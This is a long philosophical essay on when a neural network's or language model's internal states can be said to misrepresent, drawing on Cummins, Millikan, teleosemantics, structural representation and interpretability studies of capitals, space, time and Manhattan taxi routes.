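The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan raises a similar objection to the chess machine in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. Cummins holds that a representation gets its content by sharing a structure with what it represents. Millikan replies that, on a suitable reading, the grid could represent any chess position. Something has to select one rule for matching grids to positions, and she thinks the right rule is the one that the grid's user, here the rest of the program, is designed to follow. She also finds it peculiar that, on Cummins's view, a system could apply a representation correctly and still break down because the representation was upside down for that system.

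Millikan's objection seems right for networks, but their states can still be wrong. Error requires only that the reading rule *c* stay the same from one occasion to the next, rather than adjusting so that *c*(*r*) always fits the target. The rule can depend on how later layers generally respond to the state. If they respond to a value of 4 in whatever way suits 4 °C, a unit at 4 is wrong on a day when it is 2 °C. We do risk losing the forced errors, since a rule taken entirely from the later layers may well assign *zero or colder* to the value 0.

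Some consistent errors may also turn out not to be errors. Cummins mentions a trout whose jumping routine compensates for the way water bends light. If the trout came to represent the positions of insects correctly, it would jump to the wrong place. He concludes that correct representations are not always useful. But in a network, training adjusts all the layers together. If the temperature unit always reads two degrees high and the next layer always corrects for it, we have little reason to call the unit wrong rather than say it uses a different scale.

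The strongest argument for Cummins's side came later, in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006). Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues argue there that a representation can have content that the system containing it cannot currently exploit, and that any theory fit for cognitive science must allow for this. They direct the argument against teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, that base content on function.

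An image recogniser trained to name animals might have a layer whose states also vary with the direction the animal is facing, even though no later layer uses this. An engineer could then attach a small output layer and train it to report the direction. If content depends on use, the old states would begin to represent direction only when the engineer attached the new layer, even though their values did not change. It seems more natural to say that the new layer learned to use something that was already there.

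But this is risky as a general principle, because it implies that the retina represents every object that a sufficiently complicated decoder could identify from it. Even if the direction was part of the content all along, the earlier states could not have been wrong about it. Nothing in the network had the function of representing direction, so the content had no target to mismatch. In Cummins's own terms, unexploited content can't be in error until something applies it.

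### Whether "function" smuggles in the target

In the chess program, a programmer created and named a variable for the position after M. Nobody does this for the internal states of a trained network, so their targets would have to come from somewhere else.

Cummins says that the target is what the system "expects" to find when it uses the representation. By this he means an assumption built into the system's design, not a literal expectation. For example, the rest of a program may be written on the assumption that CURRENT_POSITION holds the current position. He denies that the target is whatever the system would need to represent to succeed, because a chess program might reject a terrible move only because it got the consequences wrong, and that would still be an error. Millikan comments that Cummins's talk of what a system "intends" is also a metaphor, and that he has to explain it by appealing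 to purposes, such as what evolution selected a mechanism for.

Johnson's dissertation *Structural Semantics* (2002), which defends a revised version of Cummins's theory, illustrates the point with a faulty computer program. The program is meant to average five grades: 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71. They add up to 379, so the average is 75.8. But the program runs its loop once too often, divides by six and displays 63.2.

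Johnson notes that "function" could mean either the mathematical function that the program computes or the program's purpose. On the first reading, the target is the sum divided by six, so the program hits it and there is no error. On the second, the target is 75.8 and the program misses. But then we have to explain where the purpose comes from without relying on anyone's intentions, and in this example the obvious source is the programmer.

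The same choice between mathematical function and purpose arises for a neural network. Barring hardware faults, each layer always computes the mathematical function that its weights define, so if that function set the target, no internal state could miss it. Only a purpose can supply the target, so Cummins's account of error depends heavily on the notion of function. He acknowledges that a theory of content needs a separate theory of how targets are set, and Johnson reports that Cummins found the existing theories of function unsuitable. Many of them, for example, assign a function to a type of state, while Cummins needs the same type of state to have different targets on different occasions. He therefore assigns functions to the mechanisms, and each state inherits its target from the mechanism that produces it.

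One of his own objections also threatens this solution. He argues against theories that derive content from evolution by repeating Fodor's point that natural selection can't determine whether a state in a frog's visual system represents flies or small dark specks, provided enough of the specks are flies. If selection can't determine what the state represents, it is hard to see how it could determine whether a mechanism's function is to represent where the flies are or where the specks are.

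The neuroscience paper *What are neural representations* adopts Cummins's account of function and accepts that what a state represents therefore depends on the explanation researchers are giving. This account would make it easy to give a network targets, but those targets would change with the researchers' interests.

A vague target may sometimes be enough. For the horse unit, we could take the target to be the kind of animal in the current image, which is fairly uncontroversial for a network trained to label animals. But we would still have to decide between the contents *horse* and *horse or cow at night*, and the theory gives little help with that. Cummins looks for content in the structure of a representation, and a unit that is only on or off has almost no structure. Millikan quotes him as saying that the content of such a detector would be "disappearingly small". The problem he was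 tired of therefore remains for single units, though perhaps not for richer states.

To call a network's state wrong on this theory, we need to know what the state is supposed to represent without inferring that from the state itself, and we need a rule for reading the state that we haven't adjusted to fit the disputed case. We have neither for Gemma's additions yet. Probes can read both the right digit and the wrong one from its states, so we haven't established which rule for reading them is correct. The user's target is the sum, but that doesn't show that any part of the model has the function of representing it, since only training could have given a part that function.

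## How training could fix what a state is supposed to represent

Every healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it, which is why a doctor sees it as defective and not just as a lump of muscle.

Many philosophers use history to explain what a state is supposed to represent. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the abstract of a talk about an early language network, defines a function as an effect that an evolutionary process has selected. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept them alive long enough to have children. Their hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help them survive, so it isn't a function. Even a heart that doesn't work has this history, so the history sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet, without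 anyone having to intend it.

No programmer assigns functions to the internal states of a trained network, so Cummins's theory of error needs another source for them. Training might provide one, since it resembles evolution in keeping some dispositions and removing others because of their results. If teleosemantics is right that content depends on function, training might settle what a network's states are supposed to represent.

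### From function to falsehood

A stopped heart fails to perform its function, but it isn't false. Teleosemanticists therefore look for functions that a state can reliably serve only when the world is a certain way.

*Teleosemantics*, a book chapter on the theory, illustrates this with monkeys that have three alarm calls. The leopard call makes them climb trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each response helps them survive only in a certain situation, and according to the chapter, a call is true when the response to it would be appropriate. If a monkey gives the leopard call when there is no leopard, the call is false and the others climb needlessly.

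Following Millikan, the chapter distinguishes the *producer* of a signal from its *consumer*, here the monkey that hears the call, and holds that the consumer's behaviour determines the signal's content. Within a single animal, the visual system may produce a state that the system controlling the muscles consumes. In a neural network, the layers before a state produce it and the layers after it consume it. According to Millikan's theory, the content is whatever had to be true, on past occasions when the consumer's response succeeded, for that success not to be an accident.

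This condition doesn't have to hold often. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. A leopard call could likewise mean *leopard* even if nine out of ten calls were false alarms, provided the tenth saved enough monkeys for the calling to persist. A working part can also produce a false state, as a healthy eye can in fog.

Fred Dretske's 1986 essay "Misrepresentation" also appealed to function, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state cannot indicate something that isn't so, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it, like a fuel gauge that sticks at "full". The philosopher Karen Neander likewise focused on the system that produces the state. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state.

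Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows for more kinds of history. It bases content on *task functions*, as Rupert (2021) explains in a commentary with the same main title. A system has a task function if it reliably brings about some outcome in varied circumstances and this behaviour has been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to the system's own survival. A state's content is the correlation or structural correspondence that helps explain why the behaviour succeeded and became stable.

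Rupert gives the example of people learning to sort images into two kinds, A and B. They form inner units that respond to one kind or the other and trigger the matching answer. Because the units correlate with the right images, people often answer correctly, receive rewards and keep the routine. The units therefore represent those images. This process doesn't involve evolution, and it is close to how an image recogniser learns.

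### The frog and the bacterium

A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. In the wild these are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a thrown pellet. Whether it has made a mistake about the pellet depends on which version of teleosemantics is right.

On Millikan's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. The rest of the frog benefits from the snap only if the target is food, so the state means something like *food*, and the pellet is not food. Neander disagrees because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, and the pellet is one. On her view, the state would be false if, for example, a frog with damaged vision produced it in response to a large snail.

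*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Shea's theory and agrees with Millikan about the pellet. Frogs kept the disposition to snap because the small black things were flies, or nutritious objects, not because they were small and black. This partly answers Fodor's objection that selection cannot separate flies from specks, since only one of the two properties explains why snapping helped. But "fly" and "nutritious object" are still two possible contents. When a frog snaps at an edible beetle, its state is false if it represents a fly and true if it represents a nutritious object, and frogs may never have met enough edible beetles for their history to settle which content is right.

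Dretske's essay discusses even simpler creatures, bacteria containing tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward towards the north, so bacteria that follow it north swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. A southern bacterium moved to the northern hemisphere swims up to the surface and dies.

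We could say that the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, and that they misrepresented it. But we could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which they did correctly, and that the bacterium died because the field no longer led to safety. Millikan prefers the first reading, because oxygen-free water is what the bacterium needs when it swims.

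Dretske concluded that such a simple system does not clearly misrepresent anything. He thought that determinate error requires an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones. No single cue is then common to all the cases, which gives us more reason to say that the state represents the thing itself. A network may recognise a horse by its mane, its outline or its legs, which meets part of this requirement. But its list of cues is fixed once training ends, so its state could still mean that any one of these cues is present.

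The disagreement between Neander and Millikan also affects whether the horse unit is wrong when it fires for a cow at night. If the unit represents whatever visible pattern the earlier layers learned to respond to, it may be right about a cow that shows the same pattern. If its content depends on what the later layers need to produce the correct label, the unit is wrong.

Some philosophers respond by giving function a smaller role. In *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, Collins (2009) follows Millikan in using function to explain why something is a representation at all, but not what it represents. On his account, causal history determines what the state is about, and preserved structure determines what the state attributes to it.

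### Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to lower a measure of error. Unlike natural selection, it usually works on one network rather than a population, and nothing reproduces. It also changes a weight because a slightly different value *would have* helped, whereas evolution keeps a trait because it did help. On Shea's theory, however, learning from feedback can also fix what a state is supposed to represent, and such learning doesn't involve reproduction. Over many steps of gradient descent, dispositions that keep the error low tend to survive, and those that raise it tend to disappear.

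Some patterns in a trained network are side effects of training or left over from the random starting weights. A state has a function only if its effect on the output helps explain why training kept the weights that produce it.

Rupert has two doubts about Shea's theory. He suspects that learning in brains is too messy to give a definite function to every part that seems to represent something. This is less of a problem for networks, because gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight. He also objects that cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour rather than success. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked for pieces of furniture, which is neither a success nor a failure. We could likewise explain a network's outputs without calling any of them successful. But to call a state *wrong* we need a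 standard, and the error measure is at least one that helped to produce the network.

The world can influence training only through the inputs and the target outputs. If the facts had been different but the inputs and target outputs had been the same, identical training would have produced the same weights.

A network's states may represent more than data, even though training acts on the network through data. Evolution also works through intermediaries. A fly helps a frog only through the nutrients that reach its blood, yet we don't conclude that the frog's visual state represents those nutrients. A better test is to look for cases in the system's history where one candidate target was present without the other, and to check which one the feedback depended on. A frog that swallowed something fly-shaped but indigestible got no benefit, so the feedback depended on food and not on shape. For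 networks, the answer depends on the kind of training.

In supervised classification, the target output is a label, usually from a person. Suppose the training images for the horse unit include some night cows with the correct label, "cow". Whenever the unit fires for one of them and pushes the output towards "horse", the error rises. Training kept the unit because it helped identify horses, despite its errors on cows, so *horse* is a better account of its function than *horse or cow at night*. Theories based on correlation alone could not give this answer. The explanation also works if the unit made mistakes throughout training, a case that was a problem for Dretske's idea of a learning period.

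But suppose the people who labelled the images also mistook the night cows for horses. Training would then have favoured firing for those cows, because the feedback depended on the labels even when they were wrong. If such mistakes were rare, we can still say that training kept the unit because it responded to horses, since horses are what usually led people to write "horse". If they happened all the time, it is better to say that the unit represents *what the labellers call a horse*.

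Adding images to a language model's training doesn't automatically provide a target in the world either. CLIP is a network that learns which captions belong to which images. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) doubt that its states have functions that involve the world, because the only standard in its training is whether image and caption match.

**Reinforcement learning.** The network acts and receives a reward that depends on the result. This is the closest parallel to the frog, because a robot whose hand closes on empty air has failed to pick up the cup, whatever anyone believes. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and other recent models whose training links perception and action to success. They contrast these with a language model attached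 to a robot without further training. The robot's failures never change that model's weights, so the model's states gain no new functions. A reward can also miss the intended result, because if a camera is used to check whether the cup is on the shelf, the reward depends on what the camera registers.

**Next-token pretraining.** The wanted output is the next token, a word or piece of a word, even in a false sentence.

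**Fine-tuning on human ratings.** Developers then adjust most chatbots to produce answers people prefer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* describes a common method in which reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. The feedback now depends on people's approval, and people may approve of an answer because it is true.

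### The capital of Australia

Suppose a text collection contains 100 passages with the words "The capital of Australia is". In 60 of them the next word is "Sydney", and in 40 it is "Canberra", which is correct. When a model trained on the collection is given these words, it goes into an internal state that favours "Sydney".

The error measure in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of *q* and "Canberra" the rest, its average error over the 100 passages, in bits, is

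*L*(*q*) = −0.6 log₂ *q* − 0.4 log₂(1 − *q*)

The average error is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is about 0.97. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 90 percent would have *q* = 0.1 and an average error of about 2.05. Training on these passages would therefore push a well-informed model towards "Sydney".

Suppose also that 25 of the 60 "Sydney" passages are jokes, stories or lists of common mistakes, whose writers aren't asserting that the capital is Sydney. That leaves 35 writers who sincerely assert that it is Sydney and 40 who assert that it is Canberra.

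| Target of the state | What the target is here | A state that favours "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | "Sydney" in 60 passages, "Canberra" in 40 | hits, as the best available forecast |
| What writers assert | Canberra, by 40 to 35 | misses |
| What raters approve | Canberra if they check, perhaps Sydney if they rely on memory | misses if they check, may hit if they don't |
| The world | Canberra | misses |

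When the target is the next word, the state's content is a forecast, such as *"Sydney" comes next with a probability of 60 percent*. A passage that continues with "Canberra" doesn't make this false, just as a dry day doesn't falsify a 60 percent chance of rain. When the target is the world, the content is *Sydney is the capital of Australia*. So the training history determines both the target and the content, which Cummins wanted to keep independent. Error is still possible, because past occasions fix what the state should match, and that may be absent on the present occasion.

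*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* describes a similar case, in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" then names the wrong capital, even though it correctly predicts what people write.

The paper also points out that the whole model's task does not determine the targets of the states inside it. To predict the text of someone who is bad at geography, a model might rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Or it might first represent the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. In that case, an early state could have the world as its target even though the output's only target is the next word.

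To find out, the paper suggests altering a layer so that it corresponds more closely either to the real capitals or to the word statistics, and comparing the effects on performance. Cases like Sydney are useful because the word statistics don't match the real capital. But "performance" has to mean success at the task the model was trained for. The paper criticizes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on this ground. They disturbed the internal representations of cities' locations in two language models and counted correct answers about countries. These models had learned only to predict words, so by the paper's standard, success for them meant giving probable answers rather than true ones.

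### Text, human beliefs or the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case that some language models have the world as a target. They accept that a model's *proximate* function, its immediate job, is to predict the next token, which concerns only text. But the model may also have *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing that job, as a heart moves blood by contracting.

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to lower

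*L* = −log *σ*(*β*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Here *a* is the answer the judges preferred and *b* the one they rejected. *r* is the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning, *β* is a positive constant, and *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error falls as *a* gains probability relative to *b*. If *a* is "Canberra" and *b* is "Sydney", training strengthens the internal states that lead to "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training selects these states because they carry information about the world, and so gives them the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, which then count as failures to perform this function.

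*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even a model trained to answer questions learns only which sequence is most likely to follow another in its data, without knowing that these are questions and answers. This fairly describes fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same kind of error measure as pretraining. It doesn't fit the formula above, under which an answer can become more probable because judges prefer it, even if it hardly ever occurs in the data. A theory of function also doesn't require the model to know that it is answering questions, just as it doesn't require a frog to know that it has representations.

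A more serious problem is that the formula includes the judges' choice but not the actual capital of Australia. If the judges wrongly preferred "Sydney", training would strengthen the states that lead to "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, challenges the use of teleosemantics for language models on the basis of their selection history. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together) and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026) raises a similar objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, that language models' connection to the world derives from human raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolved to feed and flee, whereas the standard for language models is linguistic adequacy.

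These objections succeed when raters judge from memory or choose whatever sounds convincing, but they are weaker when raters look up the answers, because what they approve then depends on the facts. Children also learn many words from adults who approve or correct them, and we don't say that a child's idea of a bird represents *what my parents call a bird*. The comparison is imperfect because children see birds for themselves, while language models depend entirely on what others provide. Still, if ideas learned from a teacher always represented the teacher's beliefs instead of the world, people could not think about much of what they learn at school.

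So whether fine-tuning gives a state the function of representing the world depends on how the fine-tuning was done. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where the training emphasised factual accuracy. If none of the rated questions were relevant to geography, the state that favours "Sydney" would keep whatever function pretraining gave it.

They also answer an objection by Grindrod, who finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, given that pretraining accounts for most of its abilities. They reply that ability and meaning are separate, and that fine-tuning can add a new standard of correctness even if it improves performance only slightly. This seems right, since a small change in what counts as success can give an existing part a new function, as when feathers that first kept animals warm later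 helped them fly.

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent* that the models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. For the question about Australia, the target would be the kind of answer the company wants its model to give, which may not be the true one.

The argument about pretraining is more tentative. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. A model that tracks the situation a text describes can therefore predict new text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences, so training should favour states that track situations.

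Goldstein and Levinstein's best example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They report that probes could read from its internal state whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers changed the board encoded in that state, the model's predicted moves changed too. The training data never described the board, so training a model to predict text can apparently select for states that track something the text does not mention.

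But the Othello example cannot show whether a state represents the text or the world when the two disagree, because they never disagree in that game. The list of moves completely determines the board, and no transcript contains the equivalent of a false claim about a capital. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* could therefore describe the internal board as a very compact summary of which moves follow which.

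Ordinary text reflects both facts and common mistakes. In the invented collection, the sentence "The capital of Australia is" often continues wrongly, but news reports in the same collection might mention ministers flying to Canberra and embassies opening there. A state that tracked the actual seat of government would help to predict those reports. A single model could thus contain one state whose function is to track where Australia's government sits and another whose function is to track how people finish a familiar sentence. The world can also influence text without going through anyone's beliefs. Weather stations, for example, produce logs automatically, and a model that learns from them gets feedback that depends on the temperatures themselves.

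Goldstein and Levinstein claim more generally that the way language models learn satisfies the teleosemantic requirement of selection. They concede that pretraining does not directly push a model to represent the world or the truth, but leave open that it may do so indirectly, as a means to better predictions. Their claim is plausible, but it does not answer *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, because a state could satisfy the requirement by having the function of tracking word statistics. Showing that a state is wrong about Australia requires the further claim that training selected it for tracking Australia.

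Even if a state is supposed to represent the world, we may not have a name for its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that networks may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. A state that seems to confuse capitals with large cities might be correctly tracking some property we have no word for.

### The same weights without the training

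If content depends on history, two identical systems can differ in what their states mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson described the most famous case in 1987. As Landau and Keren retell it, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, called Swampman, behaves like the original but has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. On classical versions of teleosemantics, his inner states represent nothing, so they can't be false. Many people take this as a reason to reject such theories.

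Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But once Swampman starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback, some of his behaviour becomes stable because it succeeds, and his states acquire content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a counterpart for networks, Swamp LLM, an untrained model whose randomly set weights match those of a fully trained one by chance. They conclude that its states represent nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

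In a second version, a model is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned. They hold that the pretrained-only model has whatever contents pretraining can provide but lacks those that depend on human preferences.

Suppose Swamp LLM and its trained double both complete the sentence about Australia with "Sydney". Both sentences are false, and the two models' internal numbers are identical. But if the trained model's state has the world as its target, that state is false, while the identical state in Swamp LLM is neither true nor false. Someone who finds this absurd will want a theory that bases content on what a system is like now.

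Someone who thinks a state's history fixes what it represents can point out that we already accept that otherwise identical things can differ because of their histories. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. A pile of tissue that looked like a diseased heart by chance would not be malfunctioning, because nothing in its history gave it a function.

The comparison with banknotes also shows a drawback of this view. Nobody can tell where two identical notes came from by examining them. Similarly, if a state's function depends on training, measuring a network's weights or internal states cannot by itself show that a state is false. Researchers also need to know what feedback the network received, and companies often do not publish the details.

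The chance of getting a trained model's weights at random is negligible, and an ordinary copy of a trained network is not a swamp case, since it has its weights because training selected them in the original. But engineers sometimes make a new network by averaging the weights of two trained ones. Training selected the weights of each original, but it did not select the combination. If the new network has a state that neither original had, that state has no function from training until someone trains the network further.

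## Map-like states and how they can be inaccurate

A paper map of a coast shows which towns are neighbours because its dots are in the same order as the towns. The dots would have this order even if they were accidental ink spots. Maps therefore appeal to people who think what a state represents should depend on what the system is like now, not on its history.

A map can also be wrong without containing a sentence. If the dot for a town is too far north, the map misplaces the town. The dot is wrong only in its position relative to the other dots.

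Philosophers call a state that represents in this way a structural representation. Iwan Williams explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* that this requires a way of pairing internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Suppose we pair state *a* with town *A* and state *b* with town *B*. If *a* stands in a relation *R* to *b*, then *A* must stand in a corresponding relation *S* to *B*. The two relations can be of different kinds, so in a network *R* might be the distance between two lists of numbers, and *S* the distance between two towns in kilometres.

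Perhaps the most famous example is in the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for adjacent spots strongly excite each other. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through these connections before the rat moves, to find the shortest path. If someone put a wall between two adjacent spots and the cells for those spots kept exciting each other, the rat's map would be wrong about whether the rat could go directly from one spot to the other.

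### Churchland's alternative to truth

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that we judge networks by this kind of accuracy instead of by truth. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman report in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* that he argued that truth applies to beliefs that something is the case, but much of what people and animals know, such as a dog's knowledge of how to swim, does not consist of such beliefs.

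Training arranges a layer's possible states so that some inputs produce states close together and others produce states far apart. Churchland treats the space of these states as a map. The map has what he calls *representational success* if the distances between its points match the similarities between the things they stand for. A single point cannot have this success on its own, just as one dot on a blank sheet is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

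The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this approach gives us no way to compare different networks. If a concept's content is its position in a network's space, two networks can share the concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions. Networks with different numbers of units have spaces with different dimensions, and even in two networks of equal size, the fifth unit of one need not correspond to the fifth unit of the other.

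Churchland proposes comparing the distances between points instead of their positions. Suppose a layer with two units puts *horse* at (0, 0) and *cow* at (3, 4), while a layer with three units puts them at (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 6). The coordinates differ, but the distance is 5 in both layers. Distances let us compare the shapes of two maps, but they don't show that the maps are of the same thing, because one network could arrange four animals in the same shape that another uses for four makes of car.

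Guarini and colleagues trained small networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female. They trained one network on 44 photographs and tested it on 45 others, then swapped the two sets for a second network. Both networks classified about 89 percent of the new faces correctly, but they grouped the faces differently. Networks trained on all 89 photographs classified every one correctly and could still differ in how they grouped them. Guarini and colleagues point out that two contradictory theories cannot both be true, whereas two conflicting maps of this kind could apparently be equally successful.

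This may be less of a conflict than it seems, since both networks could be accurate if one groups faces by jaw and the other by eyebrows. Their objection about distance is harder to answer. Churchland assumes straight-line distance, but there are other measures, such as city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. From (0, 0), the point (3, 3) is closer than (5, 0) in a straight line (4.2 against 5) but farther away in city blocks (6 against 5). Unlike a street map, a space of faces has no obvious preferred measure, so we can't say whether the network has preserved the similarities between faces until we choose one. Guarini and colleagues conclude that we should judge such a network's reliability by how well it classifies.

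But the rest of the network may narrow the choice. The next layer responds to only some of the differences between states, and the others can't affect how the network uses its map.

### Four towns on a line

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network has an internal state for each town, and these states also lie on a line, but in the wrong order. The state for A is at 0, C at 1, B at 2 and D at 3.

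| Pair | Distance on the road | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 2 |

Four of the six distances are wrong. If the network uses the map only to tell which of two towns comes first along the road, the map is more accurate, because only B and C are in the wrong order. A map's accuracy therefore depends on which relations we take it to represent.

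But suppose we swap two labels, so that the state at 1 stands for B and the state at 2 stands for C. All six distances are now correct, although the network hasn't changed. Of the 24 ways to assign the four towns to these states, only this one and its mirror image make every distance correct. If we are free to choose the assignment that fits best, the map can't be wrong about the order of the towns, just as the horse unit can't be wrong if we are free to take it to mean "horse or cow at night".

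The states can therefore be inaccurate only if something other than resemblance determines which state stands for which town. This is Cummins's requirement that the target be independent of the content. A natural candidate is how the states arise and are used. If the state at 2 occurs when the input is about B, and later layers use it to answer questions about B, then it stands for B and is in the wrong place. Collins proposes a similar split between the roles of causal history and structure.

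### Why correspondence is not enough

Even with fixed labels, a correspondence is easy to find. We can pair any four states with any four towns, then define a relation that holds between two states exactly when the first state's town is north of the second's. This relation matches the one among the towns exactly, even if the states come from a network that has never processed anything about geography. Iwan Williams traces this kind of worry back at least to 1928, and says that an account based on correspondence alone would classify any structure as a representation, with wildly indeterminate content.

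The usual reply is that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. Williams, following Shea, divides this into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and we could perhaps pair them with objects so that their shades match some relation among the objects, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might even be sensitive to the distances between its own states, but the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how well the frog catches flies.

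Suppose the network with the four towns sets how much fuel a van gets. For the 2-kilometre trip from A to C, it gives the van enough fuel for 1 kilometre, and the van stops halfway. The relabelled map is accurate but doesn't explain this failure. The original reading explains it, because the network used the state at 1 as the state for C.

This reply also limits how wrong a map can be. If a correspondence has to explain success, there must be some success, so a map of the towns has to be accurate enough to be useful at least some of the time. A network whose states for the towns were arranged completely at random would have no map of the road, rather than a very false one. Someone who accepts that training history can fix a state's function might allow a worse map, but it must still have been useful at some point.

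### Colour, space and time in language models

Language models contain many correspondences that look like maps. Williams describes an early example that Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013. If you subtract a small language network's list of numbers for "man" from its list for "king" and add the list for "woman", you get roughly the list for "queen". Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the similarities between a model's internal states for colour words, such as "violet" and "olive", match the similarities between the colours themselves to a modest but statistically significant degree.

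Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found similar maps of space and time in two families of language models, Llama 2 and Pythia. When a prompt named a place or a historical event, a linear probe could estimate its location or date from the model's internal state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its estimate increases steadily as the state moves in a particular direction. States for events lay along this direction roughly in the order the events happened. If a model's state for a battle lay farther along this direction than its state for the treaty that followed, the model would seem to represent the two events in the wrong order.

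However, Williams gives two other explanations for findings like these. They could be a coincidence, or the structure of text could resemble the structure of the world. Texts may use the names of similar colours in similar ways, for example, so states that mirrored only these patterns of use would also mirror the colours. The resemblance to the colours would then be a side effect that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a map-like state that puts a town in the wrong place might be an accurate map of how people write about the town.

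There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations among their states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions about capital cities, and found that certain layers turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the state. When the researchers added the same list to the states for "China" and "Somalia", the model tended towards "Beijing" and "Mogadishu" respectively, but the intervention did nothing in 37 percent of cases.

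It is harder to show that a correspondence with the real world explains the model's success. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on the locations of cities, pushing the model's state for a city away from the city's true coordinates made the model much worse at naming the country the city is in, while pushing it towards them helped only a little. This suggests that something along those directions affects the model's answers. But Williams notes that Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of disturbing a correspondence to word statistics, which might have been just as large. He concludes that models trained only on text could in principle have maps of the real world, but that the evidence does not yet show which models do, or what those maps represent.

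### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A street map gives researchers an exact right answer to compare a network against. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". The networks only had to predict the next move, and were never given the map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets that the routes came from. Some networks were trained on shortest paths and others on random walks between the two points.

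Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes the networks produced were possible, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the routes implied. They kept the real intersections and had the random-walk network produce routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Wherever a route could not follow a real street, they added a street that made it possible. The resulting map looked very little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "NW" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

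They also tested the networks with detours, randomly replacing some moves with the legal move the network ranked least likely. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, the shortest-path network completed a valid route only 6 percent of the time. The random-walk network still completed one 51 percent of the time when the chance was 75 percent.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map, but they inferred the networks' map from the networks' outputs. A driver with a perfect map who is often mistaken about where she is would also take turns that don't exist, so a map reconstructed from her routes would be inaccurate. Vafa and colleagues tried to rule out occasional slips by adding random mistakes to correct routes at the rate the networks made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one,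 which rules out random slips but not systematic ones.

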